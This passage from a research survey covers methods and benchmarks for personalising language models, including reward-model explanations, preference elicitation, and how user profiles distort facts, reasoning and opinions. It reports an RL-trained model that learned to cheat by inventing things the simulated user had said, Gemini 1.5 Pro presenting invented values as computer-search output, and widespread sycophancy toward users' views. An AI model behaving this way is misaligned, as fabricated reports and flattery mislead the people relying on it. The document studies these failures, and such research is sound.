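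Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scored one, which should lower its score. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scored response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the same conclusion to the end of the higher-scored one lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

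The explainer first learns to imitate mechanisms written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several for each of 4,000 pairs of responses, and He and colleagues train it with DPO to prefer those that passed both edits over those that didn't. The results for one reward model, FsfairX, on new pairs were:

| Source of the mechanisms | Pointed to the higher-scored response | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
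|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating GPT-4o | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on the edits | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The first column shows the test of fit, in which a judge model read only the mechanism and picked the response that matched it better. The trained explainer passes this test more than nine times in ten, but only 38% to 48% of its mechanisms survive both edits, across three reward models and three versions of the explainer.

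Even that standard is lenient, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of mechanisms would pass both by chance.

The edits can also change more than they should. In one example, the mechanism was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. The editor added this invitation to the weaker answer in place of an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, but removing the irrelevant question may have caused some of the increase. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) reports that the placement of an edit could change a language model's choice between candidates, whatever the edit said. It also notes that a successful edit does not show whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

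A mechanism can correctly explain why the reward model prefers an answer without being a good reason to prefer it. One prompt asked for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. The reward model scored an answer that reached $v = 24$ through step-by-step working above one that gave only $v = 4$. Removing the steps lowered the score by 3.6 points, so the reward model was rewarding the way the answer was presented, even though the answer was wrong.

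He and colleagues used such findings to correct reward models. In cases where the reward model disagreed with people, they looked for mechanisms that passed both edits and found, for example, that the model rewarded padding and polished wording. They then trained the reward models on examples in which the worse response had these features. For FsfairX, accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so more than half of the gain came from extra training rather than the choice of examples.

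This kind of testing is possible because a reward model can score any number of edited responses, each independently of the others. The results explain the reward model's scores rather than a person's preferences. If user E preferred responses for their accuracy but a personalised reward model had wrongly learned that E likes brevity, RewardExplainer could correctly report that brevity raises the model's scores without identifying E's actual reason.

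### Controlled edits with people

Researchers can run the same kind of test on people, and the results often differ from those for reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting twice to cancel out unintended changes. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair.

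Across the five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models came closest to people on list formatting, disagreeing in about 15% of cases, but disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Judge models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A mechanism that RewardExplainer confirms for a reward model could therefore easily fail to explain the preferences of the people whose choices trained that model.

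However, majority votes don't show any individual's reasons. Conjoint experiments, a standard social science design described in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), could help. Each participant chooses between options, such as political candidates, and the researcher randomly varies all their attributes at once. Because the attributes don't systematically occur together, the researcher can estimate the effect of each one. User E's two extra comparisons are a very small version of this design, with the combinations chosen deliberately instead of at random.

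### Asking the user

People can easily confirm facts about themselves. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that infers statements about a user from their computer activity, such as that they are preparing for a friend's wedding. Eighteen participants checked statements inferred from their email and rated them 76% accurate on average, and 100% accurate when the system's confidence was at its highest level.

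Reasons are harder to infer. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), users recorded why they had sent particular messages to a chatbot, and three leading models tried to guess those reasons from the conversation. The guesses averaged 2.93 on a scale where 2 means minimal overlap with the user's own reason and 3 means partial overlap. The paper attributes this partly to constraints and stakes users never mentioned.

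Movva and colleagues compared their features with the written explanations people gave for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the four or so features that distinguished the responses. To estimate how often a match would occur by chance, they used four random features that didn't distinguish the responses, and these matched 33.3% of the time. The features therefore capture some of the reasons people give.

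These comparisons use reasons that people gave without seeing the model's guess. Approval of a suggested reason is weaker evidence, as the experiment with edited film summaries showed. People also have limited insight into their own choices, so it is best to combine their answers with a test of behaviour.

### Which tests the methods pass

Most methods for inferring reasons pass the test of fit, including Balepur and colleagues' personas. Many, such as SynthesizeMe, AlignXplore+ and PB&J, also pass the test of prediction to some extent. Fewer are tested by reconstruction, although PREDICT used an early form of this test by comparing its drafts with the user's own writing.

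Few studies compare inferred reasons with the user's own, and those that do often find large differences, as Joshi and colleagues did for PB&J.

None of these methods involves editing an answer to add or remove the inferred reason and then asking the same user to choose again. To test one important reason this way, user E would need to make two or three extra choices. These could take only a few minutes, even if comparing chatbot answers takes several times as long as comparing Peng and colleagues' app screens.

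## Adapting a model's reasoning and answer to the user

A system that correctly works out that user A likes formal answers or that user E cares about accuracy still has to decide what to change when they ask something new. Adapting the presentation means giving the same solution in a different tone, length or format, or with different examples. Adapting the reasoning means using a different method, such as one without calculus for a beginner, or considering different information. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, tests whether models can do both for a new user by asking that user questions first.

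### One solution for two users

One of the benchmark's problems comes from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Girls make up 60% of the students at a party, and 40% of the students like to dance. Then 20 boys arrive, all of whom like to dance, and girls now make up 58%. The task is to find how many students now like to dance.

The benchmark gives this problem to an imaginary user, Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi. Her familiarity with basic algebra is 2 out of 5, and she wants practical, step-by-step explanations with gardening analogies. Suppose that user F, an engineer, asks the same question and wants the shortest complete solution. With $x$ students at the start, the number of girls is the same before and after the boys arrive, so

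$$0.6x = 0.58(x + 20) \;\Rightarrow\; x = 580, \qquad 0.4 \times 580 + 20 = 252$$

Lan can solve the problem without an equation. If 12 of the 20 newcomers had been girls, girls would still make up 60% of the party. None of them were, so the party is 12 girls short of 60%. Girls actually make up 58%, so the missing 12 are 2% of the party, which must now have 600 students. Before the newcomers arrived, 232 of the 580 students liked to dance, and the newcomers bring the number who like to dance to 252.

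| Part of the solution | May it change? | For Lan | For F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the problem | No | 60%, 40%, 58%, 20 boys | The same |
| The number of girls stays constant | No | No newcomer is a girl | $0.6x$ on both occasions |
| Method for finding the party's size | Yes, if the new method is valid | 12 missing girls are 2% | An equation |
| Amount of working shown | Yes | Every step | Two lines |
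| Analogies | Yes, if the quantities still match | Girls as roses in a bouquet | None |
| Answer | No | 252 | 252 |

Adding flowers to F's equation would change only the presentation. Claude 3.5 Haiku did roughly this when Li and colleagues gave it Lan's full profile. It greeted her in Vietnamese and compared the students to flowers, but solved the same equation it had used without the profile. A judge model raised Claude's score for fit from 2.82 to 4.06 out of 5. The judge gave both answers full marks for suiting Lan's limited algebra, so a high score does not show that the reasoning changed.

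### What the model has to find out

Li and colleagues start from a large set of attributes to which a response could adapt, such as technical language or the use of analogies. For problem $i$, only a subset $F(i)$ matters. The profile of user $p$ for that problem is

$$\mathcal{P}_{p,i} = \{(\theta_j, v_j, w_j) : \theta_j \in F(i)\}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

where $\theta_j$ is an attribute, $v_j$ is what the user wants on it, and $w_j$ is how much it matters. The profile depends on the problem as well as the user. The same person may want medical terminology while studying for an exam and plain language in an emergency.

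The model can't see this profile. At each turn, it either asks about an attribute or gives its answer. A judge model then grades the response $r$ on each attribute, with a top grade of 5, and the weighted total measures its fit:

$$\text{PrefAlign}(r, \mathcal{P}_{p,i}) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

Suppose a patient weights empathy at 0.8 and plain language at 0.2. A warm but technical answer graded 5 for empathy and 1 for plain language scores 4.2, while a plain but cold one with the opposite grades scores 1.8.

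A response must also be correct to succeed, however well it fits the user. The formal objective is to maximise PrefAlign among responses for which $\text{Correct}(r,i) = 1$. In the results, however, Li and colleagues report fit and accuracy separately, and a wrong answer still receives a score for fit.

Models can ask only a few questions, because each conversation lasts at most five turns. Lan's profile has 23 attributes, and the most important ones each make up 5.4% of the total weight. Five questions about one attribute each would cover at most 27%, so the model has to ask broader questions or infer the rest.

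### How the benchmark simulates users

Language models wrote 100 personas, with demographic details, Big Five personality traits and areas of expertise. Li and colleagues took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests and assigned ten personas to each problem, giving 10,000 cases. Language models also generated the preferences and the grading criteria. During a conversation, a model playing the user answers each question factually but offers no other information.

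Three graduate students checked which attributes were relevant to 20 of the problems, and agreed only moderately. The paper reports that the annotators matched the majority view 61.5% of the time on average. But when three people choose between two options, at least two always agree, so that average can't be lower than 66.7%. The figure may instead be how often the benchmark's own labels matched the majority. If so, the benchmark's choice of relevant attributes was only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

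### When asking makes the answer worse

The researchers compared three answers from each model: one without any user information, one after asking questions, and one with the full profile. They placed the second on a scale set by the other two:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{fit after asking} - \text{fit without information}}{\text{fit with full profile} - \text{fit without information}}$$

Lan's case shows how the result can be negative. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether she wanted a step-by-step solution, which it would have given anyway, and then asked her to confirm the percentages in the problem. Its final answer scored 2.56 for fit, compared with 2.82 without the conversation, which is −21 on this scale.

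The test covered 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), asking the user questions led the model to give answers that fit the user worse than generic ones. This happened to 11 of the 21 models on LogiQA, a test of logic, and to 10 on MATH-500, but to only 4 on SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning. The highest score for any combination was 40.3, or about two-fifths of the benefit of having the user's full profile.

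Newer models were not consistently better. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 23 across the ten tasks, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the scale measures each model against its own best performance, so a model that makes little use of a full profile can score well with only a small gain.

On average, the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions per conversation. Those that asked more tended to fit the user better, with a correlation of 0.445. However, when Li and colleagues made the models ask two, four or eight questions, fit improved in social reasoning but still suffered in mathematics and materials science. Asking more questions is therefore not enough if they don't reveal anything useful.

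### Why accuracy fell

Average accuracy was 65.2% without user information, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after models asked questions. About two-thirds of the total loss occurred when models had the full profile but no conversation. The effect varied by subject, with a 12.1% loss on AIME and a 5.4% gain on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems teaches models a narrow range of methods, which leaves them unreliable when a user needs a different one. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The instructions may also have contributed by leading models to put the user's preferences ahead of accuracy. After the conversation, the researchers told the model that it would be evaluated on how well its explanation matched those preferences, and called this its "primary goal".

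Another AIME problem shows two ways in which the answer can go wrong. It asks for the sum of all whole numbers $b$ below 1,000 for which $3b+6$ is a perfect square and $2b+7$ is a perfect cube. The only solutions are 10 and 361, so the answer is 371. The imaginary user is Dmitri Volkov, an archaeological surveyor in Canada, and the model is Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Information about Dmitri | Answer | Fit, out of 5 |
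|---|---|---|
| None | 371, correct | 3.11 |
| His replies to two questions | 4,131, wrong | 2.67 |
| His full profile | Unfinished, marked wrong | 4.21 |

The model asked about Dmitri's mathematical background and whether he wanted a quick solution or a deeper understanding. He replied that he had a geography degree and wanted a quick solution. The model found both correct values of $b$ and had only one possible cube left to check, but it then invented five more values and presented them as the output of a computer search. Dmitri's reply was also misleading, because his hidden profile gives top importance to detailed explanation and checking the work.

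With the full profile, the model compared the problem to surveying a site, found the first value and left the remaining calculations to Dmitri. The judge rated this response the best fit of the three and gave it full marks for self-paced learning and flexible timing, partly because it left Dmitri work to do.

In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and add a small program that learns when to consult memory, ask a question or change style for a particular user. In a test on four kinds of task, the program made responses better fit simulated length preferences, and no other method compared had a higher average success rate. The test couldn't establish whether the program itself affected the model's success rate.

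### Choosing better questions

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier PrefDisco, presents CAPE, a method for choosing what to ask a new user. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. After each reply from the new user, it updates its estimates for all the attributes, including those it hasn't asked about. It then asks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty in those estimates.

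In one example, CAPE asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who says yes about humour and the user who says no about formal definitions.

The researchers tested CAPE on four of PrefDisco's ten tasks, after removing the most common attributes to make the test harder. Each method except the average profile asked five questions, and GPT-4.1 wrote all the answers. On the scale below, 0 is the fit without user information and 100 is the fit with the full profile:

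| Method | Medicine | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama 8B, trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averages 80.8, compared with 68.5 for reinforcement learning. Using the average user's profile, without asking any questions, achieves 75.5. Five well-chosen questions add about five points, so most of the benefit comes from knowing what people usually want. Choosing the questions carefully matters less than learning which preferences go together. CAPE needed six randomly chosen questions to match its score with five well-chosen ones.

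The model trained by reinforcement learning asked every user the same questions on AIME, whatever they replied. With a more talkative simulated user, it learned to cheat by making up things the user had supposedly said earlier, which the simulator accepted. Bose and colleagues therefore used simulated users who answered briefly. Their test did not cover users who are inconsistent or change their minds, as real users may.

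### Training a model to reason from past conversations

Reinforcement learning did better when the model had to infer preferences from earlier conversations. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a dataset for this, with 1,000 simulated users and more than 20,000 preferences, most of which appear only indirectly. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention what they like to eat, and the model later has to use that detail to answer a question on another subject.

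Each history contains up to 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 with unrelated conversations about coding and mathematics added. GPT-5 generated and checked the material, and about 30% of the questions passed. The final set has 18,000 questions for training, 2,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

On a multiple-choice question, all four answers are reasonable but only one suits the user, and the model receives a reward for choosing that one. On an open-ended question, the reward depends on three copies of GPT-5-Chat, which check whether the answer reflects the preference recorded in the dataset. Jiang and colleagues used 80% multiple-choice and 20% open-ended questions.

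They first trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to imitate good answers. They then trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts at each question. Each attempt includes the model's written reasoning, so training favours reasoning that ends in a suitable answer, without anyone labelling the steps.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
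| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, short memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The small model's lead over GPT-5-Chat shows that training for the task helps, but not that the small model is better at understanding people in general. It was trained on questions produced by the same process as the test questions, though with different simulated users, while GPT-5-Chat had no such training. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, OpenAI models that reason at greater length, also did better than GPT-5-Chat. On the open-ended questions, GPT-5-Chat both supplied the training reward and graded the test, so the small model may have learned to write answers that GPT-5-Chat in particular rates highly.

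Both kinds of training question were necessary. A model trained only on multiple-choice questions did 13.1% worse on open-ended ones. Training only on open-ended questions lowered performance by 18.2% on multiple choice and by 3.7% even on open-ended questions, perhaps because the judges' rewards were less consistent.

For the version with a short memory, the model reads the history in pieces and rewrites a summary of up to 2,048 tokens after each one:

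$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q)$$

Here $C_i$ is the current piece of the history, $M_i$ is the updated memory, $q$ is the user's question and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. The same model, $f_\theta$, writes the memory and the answer. It gets the question only at the end, so it has to learn which details are likely to be useful. All the memory updates share the reward from the final answer. The memory is one-sixteenth the length of the full history, but the model has to read the full history once to write the memory.

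In tests before this training, OpenAI's models relied heavily on group stereotypes. Across all the models, accuracy was 48.9% when a preference fitted a stereotype of the user and 33.0% when it went against one. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the model had to tell the user's own preferences from someone else's, such as those in a friend's message the user had pasted in.

The reward in PersonaMem-v2 covers only half of PrefDisco's objective, because it measures whether an answer suits the user but not whether it is correct. Adding a point for correctness might not be enough. In Dmitri's case, the correct answer would score $1 + 3.11 = 4.11$ and the unfinished one $0 + 4.21 = 4.21$, so training would favour the unfinished answer. Multiplying the two scores instead would give 3.11 for the correct answer and 0 for the unfinished one.

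### Finding the relevant preferences

Most of what a model knows about a user is irrelevant to any one question. For example, user A's taste for formal drafts doesn't matter when they ask for a recipe. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewrites a general summary of the user to suit the task. Another model improves the written instructions for this rewriting, using examples of prompts and users' responses.

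In *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to select preferences by personality. Their dataset, PACIFIC, contains 1,200 preferences labelled by Big Five trait, in 20 areas such as travel and personal finance. One user enjoys concerts only when standing in the crowd near the stage, which the researchers treat as a sign of extraversion. Each question has four possible answers, one of which suits the user.

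The researchers tested models on 200 questions, without ever showing them a preference that directly gave away the answer:

| Preferences shown to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.75% | 38% |
| Five, from mixed traits | 29.25% | 61.5% |
| Five, matching the question's trait | 63% | 99.25% |
| The same five, plus two from other traits | 61.75% | 98% |
| Five matching preferences, with their trait labels | 76% | 99.25% |

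According to the paper's abstract, selecting preferences consistent with the user's inferred personality raises accuracy from 29.25% to 76%. However, the 76% result uses trait labels from the dataset, not traits the model inferred. Matching the preferences raised Gemma's accuracy to 63%, and showing it the labels added the other 13 points. When Zhao and colleagues had a search system choose the preferences without labels, accuracy was 30.25%, or 43% after they trained the system to find preferences with the same trait. The realistic gain for this small model is therefore about 14 points, not 47.

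The test also favours selection by personality. Zhao and colleagues kept only questions where the correct answer showed the same trait as the preference and the other three did not, so choosing preferences by the question's trait points towards the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.75% with only the trait labels for the preferences and answers, without seeing the preferences themselves. Real choices rarely match personality this closely. A sociable person may book a quiet hotel because they have an early flight.

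Models can also infer the traits wrongly. When asked to identify them from stated preferences, Gemma recognised high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness at least 95% of the time, but low levels of the same traits no more than 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models less likely to describe users in unflattering terms. An assistant with this bias could mistake someone who likes routine for someone who likes novelty, and recommend unfamiliar things to them.

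## How user information distorts facts, relevance and reasoning

An assistant that misjudges a user's personality may recommend the wrong hotel. Even accurate user information can do harm by changing parts of an answer that should be the same for everyone. In PrefDisco, for example, models were less accurate on average when they had information about the user.

### What should stay the same

Antibiotics don't cure flu, whatever the user believes and however they like their answers written. But a user's circumstances can change which advice is right. For example, the safe dose of paracetamol is lower for someone with serious liver disease. The underlying rule is still the same for everyone, because anyone with that disease should be told about the lower dose.

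| Part of the answer | May beliefs and tastes change it? | May circumstances change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | No | No, though different facts may be relevant |
| Whether the argument supports the conclusion | No | No |
| Safety warnings | No | Yes, if they change the risk |
| Choice between acceptable options | Yes | Yes |
| Wording, length, examples and method | Yes | Yes |

### Wrong facts

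A factual error is due to personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's information and incorrectly with it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *When Personalization Misleads* by combining the chat histories of 500 users with 1,000 questions. Half the questions were about the user and required the history. The other half were general-knowledge questions that required combining several facts. The researchers chose general-knowledge questions that were similar in subject to the user's past conversations but couldn't be answered from the history.

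The researchers tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5, with four ways of adding the history to the prompt. Accuracy on the general questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. When they added retrieved conversations, accuracy fell as they included more of the history.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The questions were deliberately confusing, and the prompts told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, which is a poor instruction for questions the history can't answer. The main results also leave out the models' accuracy without user information. Sun and colleagues say the wrong answers were skewed towards what users had said earlier, but the accuracy score counts every kind of error, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

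Their explanation is that a model's representations of the user and of facts are entangled. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a vector, $h$. Adding user information shifts this vector:

$$h' = h + v_u$$

Suppose moving along another direction, $v_f$, makes the model more likely to give the correct fact. Most shifts are not exactly at right angles to $v_f$, so they also change how likely the model is to give that fact. For example, a shift of length 2 at 120 degrees to $v_f$ moves the representation by $2\cos 120° = -1$ along $v_f$, which makes the correct fact less likely.

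As evidence, Sun and colleagues compared Llama's answers to the same question with and without user history. The internal representations of the two answers differed more when the personalised answer was wrong. This would probably happen whatever the cause, since a wrong answer uses different words from a right one. A more informative second analysis showed that, in the model's middle and later layers, user history made the correct answer less probable when it led to an error and more probable when the question required it.

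Their correction method, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), intervenes at one of these later layers. A small classifier reads the layer's vector and estimates the probability $\hat p$ that user information is distorting a fact. The hard version of FPPS removes the whole shift $v_u$ when $\hat p$ exceeds a threshold. The soft version instead adds

$$\gamma(\hat p - 0.5)(m_{\text{fact}} - m_{\text{pers}})$$

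where $\gamma$ sets the strength, $m_{\text{fact}}$ is the average vector for correctly answered general questions, and $m_{\text{pers}}$ is the average for personal questions that the model could answer only with the history. The mixed version makes the soft adjustment below the threshold and removes the shift above it. Average accuracy over the 12 combinations of model and personalisation method was:

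| Correction | Personal questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 24.3% |
| Hard | 30.6% | 79.4% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 28.7% |
| Mixed | 34.7% | 78.9% |

The hard version lowered scores on personal questions by 1 to 10 points, and the mixed version lowered them by at most 4. FPPS also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so outside developers can't use it with most commercial models. The researchers tuned its settings separately for most combinations.

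The classifier may have learned to tell general questions from personal ones rather than to detect distortion. Its training examples were general questions whose answers the user's history had made worse and personal questions that the history had made answerable, so it could succeed by making that distinction. If so, a developer could get much the same benefit by withholding the history from general questions. Neither approach obviously works for a question that needs both general knowledge and the user's history, such as "Which of my medicines shouldn't I take with grapefruit?"

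Sun and colleagues also had small language models play pupils who learned facts from larger ones. Pupils with a personalised teacher scored 10.5% lower on average, and FPPS recovered 7.0%. But the researchers prompted the ordinary teacher to explain in detail, step by step, and the personalised teacher to be concise, so shorter explanations could have caused the drop.

### Reasoning that shifts with irrelevant details

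Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check a response against. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether stored facts about a user change the reasoning a model writes before answering such requests. One question was how to tactfully advise a balding man to shave off his remaining hair, and the stored fact was "I have a distinctive nose."

The researchers selected 422 questions that require weighing trade-offs and whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. They placed one sentence about the user before each question. These sentences covered ten categories, such as age, occupation and disability. Three annotators checked whether each sentence was relevant to the question, and the researchers removed the 13% of cases where it could have been relevant.

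The model writes its reasoning in numbered steps, and another model, Qwen3-235B, assigns each step to one of 11 values. The values fall into four groups: social (norms and fairness), practical (getting things done), protective (preventing harm) and personal (feelings and meaning). With the original definitions, three labelling models agreed on 34% to 48% of steps. After 78 rounds of revising the definitions, each pair agreed on 75% to 80%.

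DriftLens then compares the sequence of values with and without the stored fact. Suppose the reasoning goes from protective to protective to practical without it, and from protective to personal to practical with it. The first measure, dynamic time warping (DTW), matches up the two sequences in order at the lowest cost:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{number of mismatched pairs in the best alignment}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}} = \frac{1}{3} = 0.33$$

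Several steps can match a single step, so dwelling longer on the same value adds nothing to the first measure. A second measure also accounts for how the overall mix of values changed, and gives 0.39 here. The kinds of added text ranked almost identically under both measures.

A model's reasoning varies somewhat even when the prompt stays the same, so Fang and colleagues measured that variation as a noise floor. They also tried adding contentless text to the prompt, such as "Hi.", a full stop or a space. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these additions raised DTW drift 11.3% above the floor, which was not statistically significant. Sentences about the user raised it by roughly 30% to 50%, and accounts of major events such as bereavement raised it by 77.8%.

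Every category of user information increased drift in all four models tested. The increases were about 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations for Qwen3-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. If drift scores follow bell curves of equal width, an answer with the stored fact drifts more than one without it 60% of the time for an increase of 0.35, and 76% of the time for an increase of 0.98. Disability and transgender status usually had among the largest effects, while age and education tended to have smaller ones.

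That ranking doesn't show that models reason differently about disabled people than about others, because the disability results combine statements such as "I use a wheelchair" and "I do not have a disability". The comparison with "Hi." also doesn't show whether the information has to be personal to have an effect. A sentence such as "The library opens at nine" might have shifted the reasoning just as much.

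The final answers often remained plausible despite the drift, although Fang and colleagues report that people found them less helpful and more distracted. They treat drift as a warning sign to investigate, not as direct evidence of harm.

Training reduced drift in three small models but had side effects. One method used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that followed the same sequence of values as a good reference answer. It cut Gemma2-2B's drift from 0.309 to 0.186, but the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.3% to 50.0%. It also lowered Phi-4-mini's drift and raised its helpfulness ratings, but people judged the model's answers free of distraction 15.4 points less often. Using DPO on pairs where the chosen response acknowledged that the detail was irrelevant raised the share of answers judged free of distraction by 3 to 12 points across all three models.

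### Irrelevant details, fewer options and flattery

Fang and colleagues added one sentence at a time, whereas commercial assistants may combine a user profile with retrieved conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) test both sources in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Their framework, PRISK, gives each model no user information, a profile, retrieved memories, or both. The profile covers ten attributes, including age, profession, health and a stated preference. The memories are invented conversations on a subject related to the question, but they don't help answer it.

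PRISK measures three problems, each on a scale where 100 is best:

- **Irrelevant personalisation.** A judge model rates from 1 to 5 whether the answer brings in personal details that the question doesn't need.
- **Preference narrowing.** The score is the share of all the options useful to this user that the model mentions.
- **Sycophancy.** A judge model rates from 1 to 5 how far the answer shifts towards the user's stated preference, compared with a general answer.

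The researchers converted the 1-to-5 ratings to the 100-point scale. The averages for 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba were:

| User information | Relevance | Useful options covered | Resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Memory | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

The paper's abstract reports average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are the drops in points from the first row to the last, with a small difference due to rounding. The drops are 46%, 51% and 71% of the starting scores. The abstract's figures don't mean that 45.9% of answers contained irrelevant details or that 61.7% were sycophantic.

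The profile caused most of the damage, and adding memory made little further difference. Relevance scores varied widely between models: given both the profile and memory, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. When a retired police officer asked about the difference between two measures of national income, Haiku gave a correct definition, then compared one of them to a city's crime statistics. A judge model penalises this comparison heavily, though it does little harm.

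Narrowing can be more serious because users can't see what an answer leaves out. For a question about ways to earn extra income, the researchers found that models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks. The models also suggested selling crafts more to women, and consulting less to people in poor health. A low score can also come from an answer that sensibly recommends the best five of 13 useful options, so the pattern of omissions is more informative than the total score.

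The strongest evidence on sycophancy comes from reversing the user's preference. Wang and colleagues asked models to evaluate philosophers and gave them user profiles that favoured one school of thought over another. When they reversed the preference, 94.8% of the responses switched direction. One profile described a follower of pragmatism who found German idealism obscure, and GPT-5.4 wrote in its response that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog". The user had asked for an assessment of Hegel's place in philosophy, so the verdict shouldn't have depended on the profile.

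The sycophancy scores are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 55.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 49.0 even without a profile or memory, when there was no stated preference to favour. The judge may have penalised ordinary differences between two answers as well as sycophancy.

PRISK also reports that adding a user profile lowered the accuracy of three models by up to 4.3% on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. This drop is far smaller than Sun and colleagues' results would suggest, probably because the questions were not chosen to resemble the user's history. User information seems to affect relevance, choice of options and opinions much more than ordinary factual answers.

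The researchers had models first consider whether the user information was necessary, but this simple remedy worked well for only one of the three problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's relevance score rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but its coverage of useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3, and its resistance to sycophancy from 0.4 to 21.0. The profile can still influence an answer that doesn't mention it.

### Deciding whether a preference applies

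Ignoring the profile altogether would prevent these problems but lose the benefits of personalisation. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, ask models to decide how much each preference should count. Their benchmark, RPEval, has three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The preference would not improve the answer | A user who likes blue asks for a reading list |
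| Support | Using it would help but isn't essential | A user who likes spicy food asks for a restaurant |
| Dominate | The answer must respect it | A vegetarian asks for a restaurant |

The label depends on the request as well as the preference. Knowing that a user likes music with a strong rhythm may help with a gym playlist, but not with audio for sleep. Software that searches memories by similarity would probably retrieve this preference for both requests, because both are about sound.

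GPT-4.1 generated 8,255 pairs of preferences and requests, and people checked a test set of 953. Annotators who disagreed with the model's label saw its explanation and could change their minds. The researchers dropped the pairs that remained in dispute, so the test set favours clear cases and may lean towards the model's view. Accuracy with one preference at a time was:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
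|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

Although explicitly instructed to judge whether each preference applied, the models used most of the irrelevant ones. With several preferences at once, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, but no model exceeded 6%.

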